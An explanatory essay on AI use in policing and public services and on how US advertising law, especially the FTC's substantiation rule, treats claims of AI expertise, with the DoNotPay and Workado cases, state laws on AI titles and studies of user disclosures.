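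Police can use AI to search more footage than officers have time to watch. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that in one kidnapping case, AI helped police get through 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. This was an early trial with no comparison group, so it doesn't show what the software missed. But an officer can watch the clip it finds, and a defence lawyer can challenge it. In NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), Britain's police chiefs predict that AI will do more than six million hours of work a year, equal to 3,000 officers. That forecast would have to allow for the hours officers spend checking the results.

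Refusing a useful tool also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A VA official wrote in a March 2025 email that the department received over two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. A small pilot had helped it decide 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days. If the quick decisions were as accurate as the slow ones, delaying the pilot's expansion would keep veterans waiting for money they were owed. The email includes no accuracy figures, so the department would need to compare a sample of the quick decisions with those of experienced staff before expanding the pilot.

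FedScoop reports that the VA's inspector general found "risks for patient safety" because the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight. The inspector general warned that the department had limited ability to monitor errors, so it may not know how often the tools help or harm patients.

A general ban may not prevent the next mistake either, because staff might ignore it. Evidence from West Midlands Police suggests that the Copilot search was already unauthorised. National policy has since combined restriction with training. In August 2026 police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). The same day, College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative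 AI* (2026) announced a course on using Copilot and recognising its limits. Deloitte's staff had also been trained, including on checking AI output against its sources, before they submitted a report citing books that do not exist.

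## How advertising law tests claims of expertise

Advertising law limits what sellers may claim about AI, so it intervenes earlier than training and bans, which affect the people who use it. In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and applies the same test to claims about a chatbot as to claims about a television antenna.

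### From the claim to the evidence

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it judges an ad by what the ad as a whole would lead a reasonable consumer to believe. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The seller isn't liable for every foolish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When an ad is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would read it. It might therefore expect a lawyer to notice that LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations rather than hallucination-free answers.

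The FTC then considers whether the claim is factual or only *puffery*, meaning praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal court that described two kinds: boasts that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and claims of superiority too vague to be more than opinion. The FTC also considers context. When one company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the FTC disagreed because the company had surrounded the phrase with grossly exaggerated claims that made customers more likely to believe it.

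A claim must also be *material*, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about how well a product works.

Finally, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. The FTC (1984) set out this *substantiation* rule in a policy statement. A seller whose ad says "tests prove" must have the tests. If an ad doesn't say what evidence supports its claim, the amount required depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller who guesses correctly has still broken the law, although the FTC may decide not to pursue the case.

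This rule is particularly useful for claims of expertise. The FTC can ask what evidence a company had when it said its program was as good as a lawyer, without having to prove that the program is worse.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *Complaint* quotes ads promising that customers could sue anyone "at the press of a button" and get an "ironclad" letter demanding payment. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for a site where the newspaper publishes young people's work.

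The FTC read DoNotPay's ads together as a claim that its service worked like a human lawyer, applying the law to a customer's situation and avoiding problems such as missed deadlines. The ads called the service a "robot lawyer," promised documents tailored to each customer's case, and told people thinking of suing over an assault that it was easier to have DoNotPay's "expertise" on their side. "Robot lawyer" might have passed as puffery on its own, but the claim to work like a human lawyer is factual, and it clearly matters to someone deciding whether to pay for one.

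The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested this claim and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. When a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for only a short phrase about the incident, then produced a half-page letter. The FTC called other claims false, including one that the service could find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a business's website using only an email address.

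The FTC's *Decision and Order*, finalized in January 2025, forbids DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service as a professional would, unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The order covers medicine, accounting, teaching and translation as well as law. DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

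The order does not ban the words "robot lawyer", so DoNotPay could use them again if it had good enough evidence. DoNotPay's chief executive had promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that the company would drop the phrase, but the FTC found it still in use in app stores in November 2023.

A settlement like this is not a court finding. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company said the case concerned a few hundred customers and services it had long ago discontinued, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer*. The order is still binding, and in 2025 the FTC put the maximum penalty for breaking a final consent order at $53,088 per violation.

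Two advocacy groups wanted stricter terms. In its replies, the FTC (2025) declined to require audits of the system or disclaimers about mistakes, because the ban on unsupported claims already addressed the alleged deception. That is reasonable for a case about advertising, but it means DoNotPay could comply by making more modest claims, without improving its documents.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported the case but distinguished it from enforcing licensing laws. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he doubted that protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a program gave accurate legal advice, or if its seller honestly advertised something less. Some sellers might now be able to support a narrower claim about legal research, since AI products answered legal research questions better than lawyers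 did in the Vals AI test. That result would not be enough to support "works like a human lawyer", because lawyers also question their clients and notice what clients leave out.

### The 98 percent detector

The case against Workado was simpler because the disputed claim was numerical. Workado advertised its AI detector as more than 98 percent accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector's model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing accurately, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Its accuracy on other kinds of text was about 53 percent, so even an excellent result on academic essays would not have supported a claim about all types of text.

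An FTC official's statement that the product "did no better than a coin toss" may be unfair. The FTC's analysis describes the 53 percent as the detector's accuracy on AI-generated text. If that is all it measured, the detector's usefulness also depends on how often it flagged human writing. A program that catches 53 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text is much better than a coin toss. But the 53 percent figure doesn't support the advertised "98 percent", whether it covers only AI text or both AI and human text.

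The order became final in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. None of the nine provisions in the proposed order required Workado to pay anything.

One of those provisions would be useful well beyond this case. It required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. Companies can normally keep such evidence private until the FTC asks for it, and the FTC usually asks privately. With a public description, a school choosing a detector could have learned that Workado's evidence came from the wrong kind of text.

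### Claims that are hard to test

The test works less well for "thinks". Suppose the FTC challenged OpenAI's statement that its o1 models spend more time thinking before they respond. OpenAI could reply that the models generate more working text, and that this improves their answers. The FTC would have to show, perhaps with a survey, that reasonable customers took the word to mean something more, such as human judgment. OpenAI could also dispute whether this mattered to customers, citing the product experiment by Inie and colleagues, in which human-like descriptions made no clear difference overall. "Understands" raises the same difficulty, and the FTC is poorly suited to decide what understanding is.

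The claim that a model is "PhD-level" is partly testable. A company can compare its model with people who have doctorates on a set of questions, but a customer may think the phrase means more than a test score can show. Elon Musk's claim of "better than Ph.D. level in everything" might even be legally safer than a modest one, because a court could decide that nobody would take it literally. The antenna case suggests a limit to this defence, since a boast printed beside a table of test results looks more like a factual claim.

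A company that advertises its product as an expert can't count on being protected by a disclaimer further down that tells customers to consult an expert. The FTC warned in its 1983 letter that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

Names taken from fiction, such as "Grok" and "Cortana", are even harder to challenge because they are not statements that can be true or false. The FTC could consider a name as part of an ad's overall impression, but it would still need to identify a false belief that the ad creates.

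### What the FTC has done since

In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC reasoned in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr created deceptive marketing itself, or knew that customers would use the reviews to deceive anyone.

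The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case did not change the substantiation rule. That case was about what customers might do with a tool, not what its seller had said about it. The FTC also cited DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement it would continue. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several later cases against false promises.

| Company | What the FTC alleged it falsely promised | Terms |
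|---|---|---|
| Air AI | Business growth, earnings and refunds | Ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software | Ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Ads targeted by listening to people's conversations through their devices | $930,000 in total |

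The large judgments can be misleading, because defendants may pay much less. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. In the Cox case, which the FTC (2026) finalised in August, the companies tried to attract advertisers by claiming that their service eavesdropped on people, which most people would find alarming. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup.

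In all these cases, the FTC could check the promises against a bank balance or a list of features. A July 2026 proposal goes further by treating AI companies' marketing as a promise to aim for the best answer that technical limits allow, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Ordinary hallucinations would not break that promise, but secretly putting another goal ahead of accuracy could. DiResta adds that a company could deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely its system is to be wrong, which would be directly relevant to claims of expertise.

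However, the proposal is mainly about companies that distort answers for ideological reasons, and about state laws that the FTC thinks pressure them to do so (FTC, 2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The policy was still a proposal when DiResta wrote on 19 August, and it would not create new legal duties by itself.

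### Laws about titles and human-like services

Some newer laws restrict the wording itself. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The law covers the product's output as well as its advertising, so a company whose chatbot introduces itself as a nurse could break the law even if its ads were accurate. The state's health licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

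Unlike the substantiation rule, AB 489 makes no exception for a system that performs well. A program that diagnosed better than most doctors still couldn't imply that it had a medical licence. That is sensible, because a licence also means that a regulator can discipline the person advising the patient. But the law covers only wording that implies a health care licence. A doctorate isn't one, so "PhD-level" would normally fall outside the law, as would "thinks".

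Other states have focused on therapy. Since July 2025, Nevada has barred AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further that August and prohibited companies from offering or advertising AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the Illinois law restricts the service itself, it could also keep people from a program that would have helped them.

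China regulates AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Its internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would have required providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to a photo caption in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* (Lim, 2026). The rules deal mainly with emotional dependence rather than claims of expertise.

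### Whether disclosures and teaching improve judgment

A general notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it might make users more cautious but can't help them tell which answers to doubt. In the experiments described earlier, AI labels and plainer product descriptions made little difference overall.

Warnings about particular answers work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The experiment is a reason not to ban human-like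 wording from chatbots altogether, although it doesn't prove that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording.

Teaching people about AI can also make them reject good advice. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a short text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this. But those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. A course in which students practise checking answers might work better than a short text, but researchers testing one would have to count the correct answers that students reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.
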